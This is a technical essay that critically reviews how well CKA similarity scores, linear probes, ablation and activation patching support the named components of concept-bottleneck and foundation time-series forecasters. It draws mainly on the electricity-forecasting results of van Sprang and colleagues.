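Write the component's values as a matrix X, with one row per time step and one column for each number in the component. Write the concept as a matrix Y with the same rows, and subtract its mean from every column of both. Linear CKA is then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator grows with the covariance between the component's columns and the concept's columns, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. If X and Y have one column each, CKA equals their squared correlation.

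*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced CKA as a score for comparing layers of neural networks. The columns of two networks' activation matrices have no common order, so CKA does not change when the columns are rotated or reordered. Rescaling the whole matrix also leaves it unchanged, but it changes when a single column grows or shrinks relative to the others.

Take a concept with the values Y = (1, 0, −1, 0) over four time steps, and three components that all contain it:

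| Columns of the component | CKA with Y | Share of Y that a linear readout recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Y | 1 | 100% |
| Y and (0, 3, 0, −3) | 0.11 | 100% |
| Y and (0, 0.1, 0, −0.1) | 0.99995 | 100% |

In the second row, XᵀX has 2 and 18 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √(4 + 324) ≈ 18.1. YᵀX is (2, 0), with a squared norm of 4, and YᵀY is 2. The score is 4 / (18.1 × 2) ≈ 0.11, even though the first column is an exact copy of the concept. In the third row, the extra column barely affects the score, but a decoder could multiply that column by 1,000, so that most of the forecast would depend on it.

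Larger matrices behave the same way. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives how irrelevant noise lowers the CKA between two otherwise identical representations. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicated columns alone can push the score towards zero, even for two representations that serve the same function.

When the concept is a single column, like the hour, one formula explains all three rows. Split the component into uncorrelated directions, its principal components. Let λᵢ be the variance along direction i, and cᵢ² the squared correlation between that direction and the concept. Then

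CKA = Σ λᵢcᵢ² / √(Σ λᵢ²)  and  R² = Σ cᵢ²,

where R² is the share of the concept's variance that the best linear readout recovers. No single λᵢ exceeds √(Σ λᵢ²), so CKA can never exceed R². If a component scores 0.99 against the hour, a linear readout must recover at least 99% of the hour's variance in that sample. A low score has no such implication, as the second row of the table shows.

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) connects similarity to decoding more generally, interpreting several similarity measures as averages over many quantities that someone might try to read out linearly. A component's name refers to only one of those quantities, so the single-column case is much easier to interpret.

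By the same formula, a component can score 0.99 even if it also contains an unrelated column with 14% of the concept's variance. More unrelated variance can be added without lowering the score further if it is spread over more columns. With fifty unrelated columns, each with 2% of the concept's variance, the score is still 0.99, even though together those columns vary as much as the concept does.

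CKA gives more weight to the directions in which values vary most to avoid a problem with measures that ignore every invertible linear transformation. As *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) recounts, such measures give the same result for any representation with at least as many columns as there are examples, so they can't distinguish between wide layers. The weighting is sensible for comparing whole networks but riskier for a named component, because the next layer can amplify or suppress any direction.

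### The scores on electricity

Van Sprang and colleagues computed the scores for their feed-forward bottleneck on three batches of 32 from the electricity test data. Like the bottleneck, the first and last encoder layers have three parts each, so the table gives ranges for these layers.

| Part of the encoder | CKA with AR | CKA with hour of day |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.36–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 |
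| Bottleneck: AR component | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Bottleneck: hour-of-day component | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| Bottleneck: free component | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Last layer | 0.35–0.46 | 0.53–0.86 |
| All layers of a model without a bottleneck | 0.12–0.39 | 0.03–0.35 |

Each named component resembles its own concept far more than any part of the ordinary model does. The hour component's score of 0.99 is high enough to establish that it represents the hour, at least on data like this sample.

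The AR component's 0.80 is harder to interpret because the AR model forecasts many customers, so its output presumably has many columns. When the concept has more than one column, a high CKA no longer guarantees that each column can be read from the component. For example, if the concept's columns are (10, 0, −10, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) and the component contains only the first, the CKA is above 0.999 even though the second is missing.

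Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found the same weakness in a real network. They deleted principal components from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with the smallest. They had to delete 97% of the components before the CKA distance from the original layer exceeded the distance between two networks that differ only in their random starting weights. By then, the accuracy of a linear classifier that used the layer to predict a sentence's sentiment had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%.

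*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) optimises artificial data to resemble brain recordings, and finds that a CKA near 1 doesn't guarantee that the data encode the task variables. An AR component could similarly match the broad pattern that most customers share but miss what is particular to each of them.

Judging from the scores in the table, the AR component seems to have lost some of the daily pattern present in the AR model it's named after. CKA is the cosine of an angle between two patterns of similarity, so two scores put limits on a third. The hour-of-day component is nearly identical to the hour and scores 0.34 with the AR output, so the AR output must score at least about 0.2 with the hour. The AR component scores only 0.12 with the hour.

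In the 2024 preprint, Van Sprang and colleagues reported lower scores: 0.61 for AR and 0.77 for the hour in the feed-forward bottleneck, and 0.58 and 0.99 in the attention bottleneck. They called 0.58 "moderately high". The feed-forward scores rose to 0.80 and 0.99 in the 2026 version. The AR score's uncertainty in the 2026 figure is ±0.02, which is small compared with its increase of 0.19. Yet the bottleneck models' errors and standard deviations are the same in both versions. The newer scores may come from newly trained models or a different calculation. Either way, it's unclear whether the model with an AR score of 0.80 is the one with the published forecast error.

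### The hour outside its component

Parts of the network other than the hour-of-day component also resemble the hour. Scores in the last layer reach 0.86, compared with at most 0.15 in the last layer of the ordinary model. Van Sprang and colleagues conclude that other parts of the model also learn to represent the concepts, and add that this doesn't affect the interpretability of the bottleneck layer itself.

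They are clearly right about the first layer, since the hour has to pass through it to reach the bottleneck. The last layer's resemblance to the hour is also unproblematic if that layer gets the hour from the hour-of-day component, and a forecaster that uses the component would probably produce such a resemblance.

The free component is a greater concern because it sits beside the hour-of-day component, so information about the hour could also reach the decoder through it. Its score of 0.45 does not rule out that it contains all the information about the hour. Suppose it held the hour as a position on a 24-hour dial, with one column for the sine and one for the cosine. Each hour would have its own position, so no information would be missing. Yet the CKA between this dial and a plain count from 0 to 23 is only 0.43, because only the count jumps at midnight.

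A free component that scores 0.45 could therefore carry the hour in full, or it could merely follow the daily rhythm of electricity use, which correlates with the hour. The ordinary Autoformer's highest score, 0.35, is ambiguous in the same way. That model receives the timestamps as input, and its low scores don't show that it has lost them.

So the resemblance elsewhere doesn't weaken the claim that the hour-of-day component contains the hour, but it does weaken the claim that only this component contains it. Van Sprang and colleagues rely on an intervention experiment to rule out the possibility that the decoder also reads the hour from the free component. CKA can't rule this out, because the score is the same either way.

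The low scores in the full figure need the same caution, because a component can encode a concept and still score near zero against it. In the worked example, the third component, which has the small extra column, scores 0.01 against the concept (0, 1, 0, −1), although a linear readout recovers that concept exactly. If the extra column were half as large, the score would round to 0.00. The hour-of-day component's scores of 0.00 with day of week, day of month and day of year therefore do not establish that it encodes only the hour. It could contain the day of the week at a twentieth of the hour's amplitude and still score 0.00.

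### Small samples and unusual windows

Three batches of 32 is a small sample. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between image models settled down at about 10,000 images. With few examples and many columns, the ordinary version of CKA is also biased upwards, as Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, demonstrate. They cite an approximation for the score of two unrelated random matrices with N rows and with P₁ and P₂ columns, which simplifies to

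CKA ≈ √( P₁P₂ / ((P₁ + N + 1)(P₂ + N + 1)) ).

Suppose the component has 100 columns and the AR output has 321, one per customer. If the rows were the 32 windows in a batch, two unrelated matrices of these sizes would score about 0.83, which is higher than the AR component's 0.80. If each row is a time step and each window has 96 steps, a batch has 3,072 rows and unrelated matrices score about 0.05.

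The manuscript's method matches each time step to the concept, which suggests that it used the larger number of rows. The other scores also support this reading, since the ordinary model's parts score as low as 0.12 with AR on the same kind of sample. That would be very hard to explain if chance alone produced 0.83. For the hour, the bias hardly matters under either reading, because the hour has only one column and the approximation therefore stays below 0.18 with 32 rows, however wide the component is.

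Murphy and colleagues recommend two controls that would remove the remaining doubt. One replaces the data with random numbers, and the other shuffles the rows so that each example's values are paired with those of a different example. In their comparison of image networks with brain recordings, shuffling hardly reduced the ordinary CKA score. For one type of recording, the shuffled and correctly matched data scored the same. Debiased CKA, which can range from −1 to 1, correctly gave about zero for both random and shuffled data.

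*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) uses a related estimator that works batch by batch and leaves out each example's similarity to itself. Applying either the shuffle or the corrected estimator to the Amsterdam components would take little compute.

Similarity scores can also be biased downwards. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that a popular estimator can give arbitrarily small values for perfectly aligned representations when researchers record only some of the neurons. This matters more for brain recordings than for forecasting models, where every number in a component is available.

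Outliers are a more practical concern. Davari and colleagues took an image network's internal values for 10,000 pictures and shifted the values for one class in a direction that kept the classes separable. CKA between the original and shifted values soon fell to 0, although one linear classifier could sort both sets with over 90% accuracy. Shifting the values for a single picture far enough also lowered the score sharply.

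A forecaster can easily encounter such an outlier, for example when a meter fails. In a sample of 96 windows with one value each, a component might have one column that copies the concept perfectly and a second that is zero except in one window, where it is ten times the concept's standard deviation. If the concept is at its average in that window, the outlier lowers CKA from 1 to 0.70. With 10,000 windows, it would make almost no difference.

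### When the score is also the training target

Van Sprang and colleagues trained the network to raise its CKA score as well as its accuracy. The discussion above assumes a network trained only for accuracy, with CKA measured afterwards, so a high score has to be interpreted differently here.

Researchers usually apply CKA to networks that weren't trained to score well on it, and it has a decent record in that setting. Ding and colleagues, who otherwise criticize it, found that it can match layer 7 of one language model with layer 7 of another that started from different random weights, and distinguish it from layers 4 and 10. A high score between two such networks suggests broad similarity, because they are unlikely to match on this one measure by accident. That reasoning doesn't apply to a network trained on the score, because it can raise CKA in whatever way is easiest. A high score then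 guarantees only what follows from the formula.

The CKA score can fall with little effect on a network's accuracy. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) connects a trained network to itself through an extra linear layer, then trains that layer to lower the CKA while keeping the answers correct. The score fell below 0.7, and accuracy stayed essentially the same.

Davari and colleagues trained an image network so that the CKA scores between its layers, drawn as a grid, formed pictures, including a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot. The network's accuracy fell from 85.9% to between 85.3% and 85.7%. In another run, they trained the network to make all its layers similar to one another, and some of the points in one class moved far away from everything else. The training objective didn't call for outliers, but creating them was evidently an easy way to change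 the score.

As far as content is concerned, the hour-of-day component could not have reached 0.99 through a trick like this. The hour is one column with evenly spread values, so the inequality between CKA and R² holds however training produced the score, and a few extreme windows can't dominate it. The AR component's score is less secure. If the AR forecasts contain a few extreme peaks, the component could get much of its score from matching those peaks while doing poorly on ordinary days. A scatter plot of the component's values against the AR forecasts would help show whether this happened.

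The training target undermines the comparison with the ordinary model, because a rise from 0.35 to 0.99 shows that the optimiser raised the quantity it was set up to raise. Van Sprang and colleagues present the rise as evidence that the model became more interpretable. That would require the rest of the network to treat the component as the hour, which training for similarity doesn't require. A high score for the hour is also easy to reach, because the hour is already in the input and the second component only has to pass it on with a larger variance than everything else. The AR forecast has to be computed from past values, and the score for that component stayed at 0.80.

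### Probes

Unlike CKA, a linear probe can weight each column of a component freely. It would recover Y perfectly from all three components in the worked example, including the one with a CKA of 0.11. For the free component, a probe that predicts the sine and cosine of the hour would show how much information about the hour the component contains far better than the score of 0.45 does.

Because a probe is this flexible, it can find patterns that mean nothing. A linear probe with 100 columns and 96 training examples can fit almost any list of 96 numbers. Testing on held-out data usually exposes this, but with time series the held-out windows may overlap the training windows. Two windows of 96 hourly steps that start an hour apart share 95 steps, so if an analyst splits the windows at random, the test set will be full of near-copies of the training set.

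Control tasks help show whether a high probe score comes from the component or from the probe itself. The analyst invents a target unrelated to the forecasting task, such as a random number for each calendar date, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe recovers 99% of the variance in the hour but only 5% of the variance in the random numbers, the 99% mostly reflects information in the component. If it also recovers 90% of the variance in the random numbers, the probe is largely memorising dates, and the 99% is little evidence that the component encodes the hour. The gap between the two results is called the probe's selectivity.

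Researchers have also applied probes to time series foundation models, which are large networks trained on many kinds of series. *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models* (2024) generates artificial series that are either constant or sinusoidal and trains a separate linear probe for each layer and sequence position. A map of how well the two classes separate shows where in the network the difference is easiest to detect.

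*On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models* tests Chronos and MOMENT on seven kinds of artificial series. Its probes predict a parameter used to generate each series, such as the slope of a trend or the size of a jump in level. They predict slopes, jumps and autoregressive coefficients with low error, and for most concepts the error stops improving after the second layer. Frequencies and time-warping are harder to predict, and errors are lower for Chronos than for MOMENT on every concept.

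These series are synthetic and don't overlap, so a held-out set is a fairer test here than it would be with windows from a single electricity record. But the main results compare layers and concepts with one another, not with a control task. Some of the probes' success may also have little to do with what the models learned. Schmalwasser and colleagues got good accuracy from meaningless random projections, and an untrained copy of Chronos might also preserve the slope of a simple trend. Running the same probes on an untrained copy would show how much training added.

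The more important result for named components is that probes trained on series with one concept each performed worse on series that combined two, such as a trend with a jump in level. The internal vector for a combined series was nearly the sum of the vectors for its two parts, with a cosine similarity close to 1 in most layers. These findings are compatible because a probe may depend on a part of the vector that contributes little to its overall direction.

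A "trend" component that passes every test on clean trends may therefore represent something else when a trend and a sudden jump coincide, as they often will in real data. The study suggests causal probes as future work, which seems right because an ordinary probe reads the network's values without changing them.

### Which claims the scores support

Similarity scores and probes mainly provide evidence about what a component contains. That evidence strongly supports the hour-of-day component's name. The AR component resembles its concept closely enough that its name isn't arbitrary, but "AR-like" would be more accurate until someone checks which parts of the AR forecast it lacks.

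Neither method can show that a component encodes only its named concept, but a probe can show that it encodes more than that. If a probe recovers the temperature from the hour-of-day component among inputs with the same hour, and a control task rules out memorisation, the component contains information beyond the hour. This extra information counts as leakage only if later layers use it. A failed probe is weaker evidence, because the component may encode the information in a form that a linear probe can't recover.

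Similarity scores can raise suspicions about exclusivity, as the free component's 0.45 does, but not settle the question. They cannot test meaning at all. In the toy forecaster, the clock had a CKA of 1 even when its weight was −1 and changing the hour moved the forecast in the wrong direction.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity measures, notes that little work has examined how similar representations relate to similar behaviour. A small experiment in the 2024 preprint bears on this. Van Sprang and colleagues trained the feed-forward model with different values of α, the weight on similarity in the loss. The bottleneck's similarity scores rose with α up to 0.5 and then levelled off. The forecast error hardly changed, with an MSE of 0.199 both at α = 0, where similarity played no part in training, and at α = 0.7. At α = 1, where the model was trained only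 for similarity, the components still resembled their concepts, but the MSE was 1.177 because the decoder had not been trained to turn them into a forecast.

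## Removing a component and measuring the forecast

Similarity scores and probes leave the model untouched, so they can't show whether the forecast depends on a component. Ablation can. An analyst removes the component, or blanks its values, and measures how much worse the model M does without component A:

Δ = error(M without A) − error(M).

To remove a component from a trained network, the analyst has to replace its output with other numbers, because the later layers still need an input. Δ depends heavily on which numbers the analyst chooses.

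### What to put in the gap

Analysts who blank a component in a trained model mostly choose among four replacements:

- *Zero ablation* sets every value to 0.
- *Mean ablation* uses the component's average over the dataset.
- *Resample ablation* uses the component's values from another input, drawn at random.
- *Optimal ablation* searches for the constant that disturbs the output least.

None of the four replacements depends on the current input, so they all delete the same information, but they can still give very different results. Suppose a component holds the hour as a number from 0 to 23. The decoder forecasts 40 megawatts up to hour 7 and 60 megawatts from hour 8, rising linearly in between.

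| Replacement | Value supplied | Forecast (megawatts) | Mean squared change in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 40 | 267 |
| Resample | A random hour | 40 or 60 | 178 |
| Mean | 11.5 | 60 | 133 |
| Optimal | 7.67 | 53.3 | 89 |

The component and the decoder are the same in every row, but the largest change is three times the smallest. Zero ablation sets the hour to midnight for this decoder instead of removing it.

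Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm the replacement itself causes, either by making the model treat the input as a different one or by creating a combination that never occurred in training, such as a midnight clock with afternoon measurements. They prove that no replacement unrelated to the input can give a smaller Δ than the best constant. The Δ of a random replacement is an average of the Δs of constants and can't be lower than the smallest of them, so any excess over that minimum is spoofing.

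The excess can be large. Li and Janson tested the small language model GPT-2 on sentences that require it to name the person who receives an object. For the median component, the optimal Δ was 11.1% of the zero-ablation Δ, 17.7% of the resample Δ and 33.0% of the mean Δ. Zero ablation made a typical component look about nine times as important as optimal ablation did. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation doesn't remove all spoofing. Its constant may also be a value that never occurs, like the hour 7.67 above.

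A component that holds the value 5 on every input shows the problem most clearly. It carries no information, and mean ablation correctly gives a Δ of zero, but zero ablation may wreck the forecast. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes a similar effect in transformers, where zeroing an irrelevant component can push later, relevant ones outside their normal range. In its experiments, preserving performance under zero ablation required keeping more components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments but repeats them with mean ablation, because zero is an arbitrary value for the model. A forecasting study could take the same precaution with little extra work.

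Li and Janson also measure the change from the model's original output rather than from the correct answer, which is the right choice for testing whether the model uses a component. If a component adds noise to the forecast, blanking it lowers the error against the true values, even though the forecast depended on it.

Ablation can't test whether a component means what its name says, whatever replaces the component. In the toy forecaster, replacing a clock of weight w with its average of 0 changes the forecast by w²/2 in mean square. A clock that pushes the forecast the wrong way (w = −1) therefore gets the same result as one that works (w = 1).

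### Components with a backup

Redundancy hides a component's importance, unlike spoofing, which exaggerates it. Suppose two components both hold the expected evening peak, and the decoder uses the larger of the two values. Setting either one to zero leaves the forecast unchanged because the other still supplies the peak, but setting both to zero removes the peak. An analyst who tested them one at a time would conclude that the model uses neither.

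Parts that hold no copy can also compensate. In language models, later layers can make up some of the loss from an ablation, which researchers call self-repair. A small Δ is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a component. The Amsterdam free component has a similarity of 0.45 to the hour, so it is an obvious candidate for a backup clock. Blanking components in groups as well as singly would help detect this compensation, and three components give only eight combinations to run.

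### Forecasts from one component at a time

Van Sprang and colleagues ran a similar test but published plots of the forecasts rather than forecast errors. They set two of the three components to zero, which they describe as close to the mean, and applied the decoder to what remained. The AR component alone gave a forecast with the right periodicity and few irregularities, much like the AR model's own forecast. The hour-of-day component gave a daily rhythm, and the free component gave the high-frequency detail, including a second, lower peak. When they kept only the free component and also ran the last encoder layer, the forecast again had many high-frequency patterns.

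These plots suggest that the components do different jobs, but they are weak evidence for the names. Electricity use, the AR forecast and the hour all repeat every 24 hours, so almost any working part of the model would produce a plot that resembles all three. Some of the rhythm may not come from the encoder, because an Autoformer's decoder also receives the recent part of the series and the timestamps of the future steps. The missing control is a forecast with all three components blanked. If that forecast already rises and falls once a day, the rhythm in the hour-of-day plot is little evidence of what the hour-of-day component does.

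Most of these plots also skip the last encoder layer and decode straight from the bottleneck, although the decoder was trained only on that layer's output. Normalisation may add to the problem. For example, if a vector is (3, −3, 1, −1) and the first two numbers belong to the hour, normalising it turns the last two into 0.45 and −0.45. If the analyst first sets the hour's numbers to zero, the last two become 1.41 and −1.41, about three times as large. Normalisation could therefore have amplified some of the high-frequency detail in plots of a single component.

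The component's forecast is better compared with the typical load at each hour than with the hour itself. A decoder that uses the hour properly should turn it into that load, which looks nothing like a count from 0 to 23. Researchers can calculate the typical load from the training data and measure how far the component's forecast is from it. A match across many customers and weeks would be considerably better evidence than a plot of one period.

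### Features removed from Chronos

Removal tests in other forecasters show that the baseline can easily be wrong. Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, used sparse autoencoders on Chronos-T5-Large, a pretrained forecaster with 710 million parameters. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's internal values as a combination of a few features from a long list, then rebuilds the values from those features. Each list had 8,192 features, with at most 64 active at a time. Mishra named the features afterwards by correlating them with artificial series that had known trends, seasons and jumps in level, but only 17.2% received a name.

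To test a feature, Mishra set it to zero, rebuilt the layer's values without it and ran the rest of Chronos to produce a forecast. Mishra measured error with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the predicted distribution of outcomes with what happened and is lower for better forecasts. All 392 single-feature ablations raised the error. Mishra concludes that Chronos uses every one of these features and can't recover their information from the others.

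The increase in error may instead come mostly from rebuilding the layer's activations with the sparse autoencoder. In Mishra's largest run, on the final encoder layer, removing any one of 200 features raised the error by about 2.37, with a standard deviation of only 0.03. It would be strange for 200 features to matter almost equally. Rebuilding is never exact, so if the comparison is with an untouched Chronos, every measured increase also includes the error from rebuilding. That error can be large. *TimeSAE*, a study of the forecaster MOMENT, reports a sparse autoencoder with an R² of 0.79, which leaves about a fifth of the variance unexplained. Each feature's own effect in Mishra's run may be only a few hundredths, with the rest of the 2.37 common to all of them.

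Mishra also removed features cumulatively, up to 64 at once. The CRPS rose from 2.61 to 25.32 when features were removed from a middle layer, but fell from 3.62 to 2.73 when they were removed from the final encoder layer. Mishra suggests that the final layer holds redundant features, some of them suited to other kinds of data, so removing them adapts the model to the test set. That may be right, but the starting scores for the three layers tested were 7.05, 2.61 and 3.62, and an untouched Chronos should score about the same each time. The starting scores evidently include some damage already, so 2.73 may still be worse than the score of an untouched Chronos. Rebuilding the values without removing any feature would show how much damage comes from rebuilding alone.

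The climb in the middle layer is harder to attribute to the rebuilding error, which is present at both ends of the curve. But when Mishra removed one feature there by itself, the error rose by 38.61, which is more than the total error with 64 features removed. If that feature was among the 64, as the ranking method suggests, removing it with the others did less harm than removing it alone. Spoofing could cause this, since the remaining features would contradict the blanked one. Chance could also cause it, because these runs used only four sampled forecasts for each of 256 windows, and Mishra calls them statistically limited.

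None of this tests whether the names are accurate. Mishra infers that Chronos relies more on detecting abrupt changes than on periodic patterns, partly because 1,024 features in the middle layer are labeled "upward level shift" and only 45 are labeled "seasonality". About three quarters of the features in that layer have no label. A better test would remove the level-shift features and check whether forecasts get worse on series with jumps but not on series without them.

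### Concepts removed from the input

A different work with the same short title puts the sparse autoencoder outside the forecaster. Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSAE*, decompose the input series into concepts and rebuild the series from them. To remove a concept, they blank it, rebuild the series and give the result to the forecaster f. With x for the original series and x⁻ for the rebuilt series without the relevant concepts, their faithfulness score is

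F = ‖f(x) − f(x⁻)‖².

Explanations with higher scores count as more faithful. On PatchTST, a transformer forecaster, their method scored 2.12 on one energy dataset, compared with 1.00 for integrated gradients, an older method that assigns importance to individual inputs. On DLinear, a simple linear forecaster, it scored 1.86 and a rival method scored 1.89.

The score rewards large changes, whatever their cause. Removing more concepts will usually raise it, and so may an unnatural series that f has never met. Poor rebuilding could raise it too, though one result counts against that worry. When Oublal and colleagues left out the training term that keeps f's output the same on the rebuilt series, the score fell from 2.12 to 1.31. (The full method's scores in that comparison, on artificial data, are identical to those reported elsewhere for the energy dataset, so the figures need checking.)

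Even a perfect score would show only that PatchTST's forecast responds to a pattern in the input. This is useful to know, but the network may have no part that corresponds to that pattern. Researchers who name a bottleneck component are making a claim about a particular part of the model, and they can test it only by changing that part.

### Removing a part and training again

Blanking a component shows how a trained model depends on it. Researchers delete the component and retrain to find out whether the model needed it in the first place. In the toy forecaster with w = 1, the forecast comes entirely from the clock, so blanking the clock destroys the forecast. But if a designer deletes the clock and retrains, the decoder learns to use the value from 24 hours earlier instead, and the error is zero again.

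The best-known removal test in forecasting is of this second kind. Some forecasters pass the series through a pretrained language model, in the hope that what it learned from text will help with forecasting. *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (2024) compares such forecasters with three reduced versions. One removes the language model, one replaces it with a single attention layer, and one replaces it with a single transformer block. The replacements start from random weights, and the rest of the forecaster stays in place and remains trainable.

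*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review, cites an ablation study in which removing or replacing the language model left accuracy unchanged or improved it, but calls the overall evidence mixed. It also warns that researchers who change the encoders, normalisation, preprocessing or tuning budget along with the language model are evaluating a different system.

The three reduced versions largely avoid this objection by keeping the rest of the design fixed. But during retraining, the remaining components can still learn new weights that make up for the missing one. Equal accuracy after retraining therefore shows that the language model was unnecessary, but not that the original forecaster ignored it. Explaining a forecast from the original system would also require the blanking test.

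### The bottleneck without its free component

Van Sprang and colleagues ran their own retraining test, in which the bottleneck had only its two named components. *Enforcing Interpretability using Concept Bottleneck Transformer Layers* gives the errors for both versions. The last two columns show the errors for the ordinary Autoformers of similar size that accompanied each set of runs.

| Dataset | Feed-forward bottleneck, with free component (MSE) | Without free component (MSE) | No bottleneck, first set | No bottleneck, second set |
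|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.207 | 0.206 | 0.280 | 0.202 |
| Traffic | 0.393 (suspect) | 0.627 | 0.619 | 0.613 |
| Weather | 0.271 | 0.260 | 0.269 | 0.257 |
| Illness | 3.661 | 3.721 | 3.405 | 3.585 |
| Exchange rates | 0.155 | 0.158 | 0.152 | 0.152 |
| Electricity transformers | 0.174 | 0.174 | 0.155 | 0.165 |

Outside the traffic row, the free component makes hardly any difference. On weather, the bottleneck does slightly better without it, but the ordinary Autoformer, which has no free component, improves by about as much between the two sets. The difference is probably variation between runs.

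The traffic figure is likely a copying error. If it were correct, it would be the one clear case of a free component that matters. The MAE is further evidence of an error, because adding the free component lowers it by only 4%, from 0.392 to 0.377, and it would be odd for the MSE to fall by 37% at the same time.

The electricity forecast doesn't need the free component. The bottleneck with AR and the hour has an error of 0.206, compared with 0.497 for the AR model alone on the same dataset. The hour may correct errors in the AR forecast, or the components may carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. The AR component's similarity of 0.80 leaves plenty of room for extra information, and without a free component, training to reduce forecast error would favor putting it there. Van Sprang and colleagues lost very little accuracy by training for similarity, which fits both explanations.

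### Did the AR model have the same task?

The gap between 0.497 and 0.206 is meaningful only if the AR model and the network forecast the same things, and results on the other datasets give reason to doubt that they do. The AR model has the lowest errors on four of the six datasets, and it would also have the lowest MSE on traffic if 0.393 is a mistake. This might suggest that the network makes too little use of its AR component.

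*Does Long-Term Series Forecasting Need Complex Attention and Extra Long Inputs? (2023)* reports the errors of nine neural forecasters on the same six datasets, with all variables included. The table compares the best of them with the AR model.

| Dataset | AR model (MSE) | Original Autoformer (MSE) | Best of the nine (MSE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.497 | 0.201 | 0.178 |
| Traffic | 0.420 | 0.613 | 0.544 |
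| Weather | 0.006 | 0.266 | 0.176 |
| Illness | 1.027 | 3.483 | 1.386 |
| Exchange rates | 0.082 | 0.197 | 0.086 |
| Electricity transformers | 0.034 | 0.255 | 0.186 |

The exchange-rate result is believable. The AR model barely beats the best network there, and *KEDformer* (2024) reports that ARIMA, a classical relative of the AR model, was the most accurate method for a single exchange rate at 96 steps, though not at longer horizons. Van Sprang and colleagues point out that simple models have beaten time series transformers before. But on weather, the AR model's error is about a thirtieth of the best network's, a gap too large to be explained by the ordinary advantages of a simple model.

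An easier task would explain the AR model's low weather errors. Researchers often run these benchmarks with either all variables or just one, and the weather errors differ greatly between the two. *Data Augmentation Policy Search for Long-Term Forecasting* (2024) reports an MSE of 0.357 for a version of the transformer FEDformer on the full weather data at 192 steps. For another version, on a single variable at 336 steps, it reports an MSE of 0.006 and an MAE of 0.062. These two figures are identical to the AR model's, though at a longer horizon.

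The AR model may also have predicted only one step ahead, since van Sprang and colleagues define it as predicting the next value. That would fit the weather result, where the next step is ten minutes away, but it fits the electricity result less well. Electricity consumption usually changes little from one hour to the next, so a one-step forecast should score far better than 0.497.

The evidence is circumstantial, but it seems more likely that the AR model forecast one variable than that it beat every transformer on weather by a factor of thirty. If so, its low errors aren't evidence that the network neglects the AR component, or that AR alone forecasts better than the whole network. The electricity figure of 0.497 would be equally hard to use, because nobody knows what the AR model would score on all 321 customers.

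### Feeding in the concepts themselves

Scoring the AR model on every variable at all 96 steps would resolve the puzzle about its errors. It would not show whether the two named components carry extra information, because the decoder might combine the concepts in ways the AR model can't. To test that, an experimenter would replace the two components with the AR output and the exact hour, widen these concepts with a fixed linear map, and train the later layers on them as usual. A third model would receive only constants in the same place.

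If the model with the exact concepts also scores about 0.206 and the one with constants does much worse, the two concepts are enough for the forecast, and the low error gives no reason to suspect leakage. If the exact concepts score clearly worse than 0.206, the learned components must be supplying information that their names don't describe. If constants do nearly as well, most of the forecast comes from the decoder's own inputs, and the bottleneck's low error is very weak evidence about either concept.

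The "AR output" needs to be chosen carefully. The similarity score requires one AR value for every time step of the input window. If each is a prediction of the series' next value, the sequence is close to a copy of the series, and a decoder could forecast from it nearly as well as from the raw data. The component could then be pure and the forecast accurate, but the reader would learn little from the name, because "AR" would mean roughly "the recent past".

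## Replacing a component's values and measuring the forecast

Replacing a component's values can test whether its name is accurate, because an analyst can predict from the name how the forecast should change. If a component named "hour of day" holds 18:00 and the analyst writes in the values for 06:00, the forecast should change from the usual evening load to the usual morning load. If it changes by the wrong amount or in the wrong direction, the name is misleading even though the model uses the component. Blanking the component can show only that the forecast depends on it, because the name doesn't imply what a forecast with no hour should look like.

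The replacement values can come from another run of the model or from the analyst. In activation patching, the analyst runs the model on two inputs and copies one component's values from the first run into the second. In a concept intervention, the analyst sets the values by hand, which is easy when the component is a single number, as in Koh's x-ray model. But the Amsterdam hour-of-day component is a block of numbers, and the only practical way to find the values that stand for 06:00 is to run the model on an input from that hour.

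### The time-shift experiment

Van Sprang and colleagues patched the hour-of-day component of their forecaster on the electricity data, in three steps:

1. They ran the trained model with the true timestamps and kept the values of the hour-of-day component.
2. They delayed the timestamps of the input window by a fixed number of hours, up to 23, and ran the model again on the same electricity measurements.
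3. During the second run, they overwrote the hour-of-day component with the values from the first. The AR component and the free component kept the values that came from the delayed timestamps.

The feed-forward bottleneck has three slices, Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃, and a tilde marks values from the delayed run. The later layers receive Stack(Z̃₁, Z₂, Z̃₃). In the attention bottleneck, the same swap replaces the second of three heads.

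With the feed-forward bottleneck, the patch returned the error almost to its original level at every delay. Van Sprang and colleagues conclude that the component represents the hour and that the model uses this concept only in the bottleneck, not in other encoder layers.

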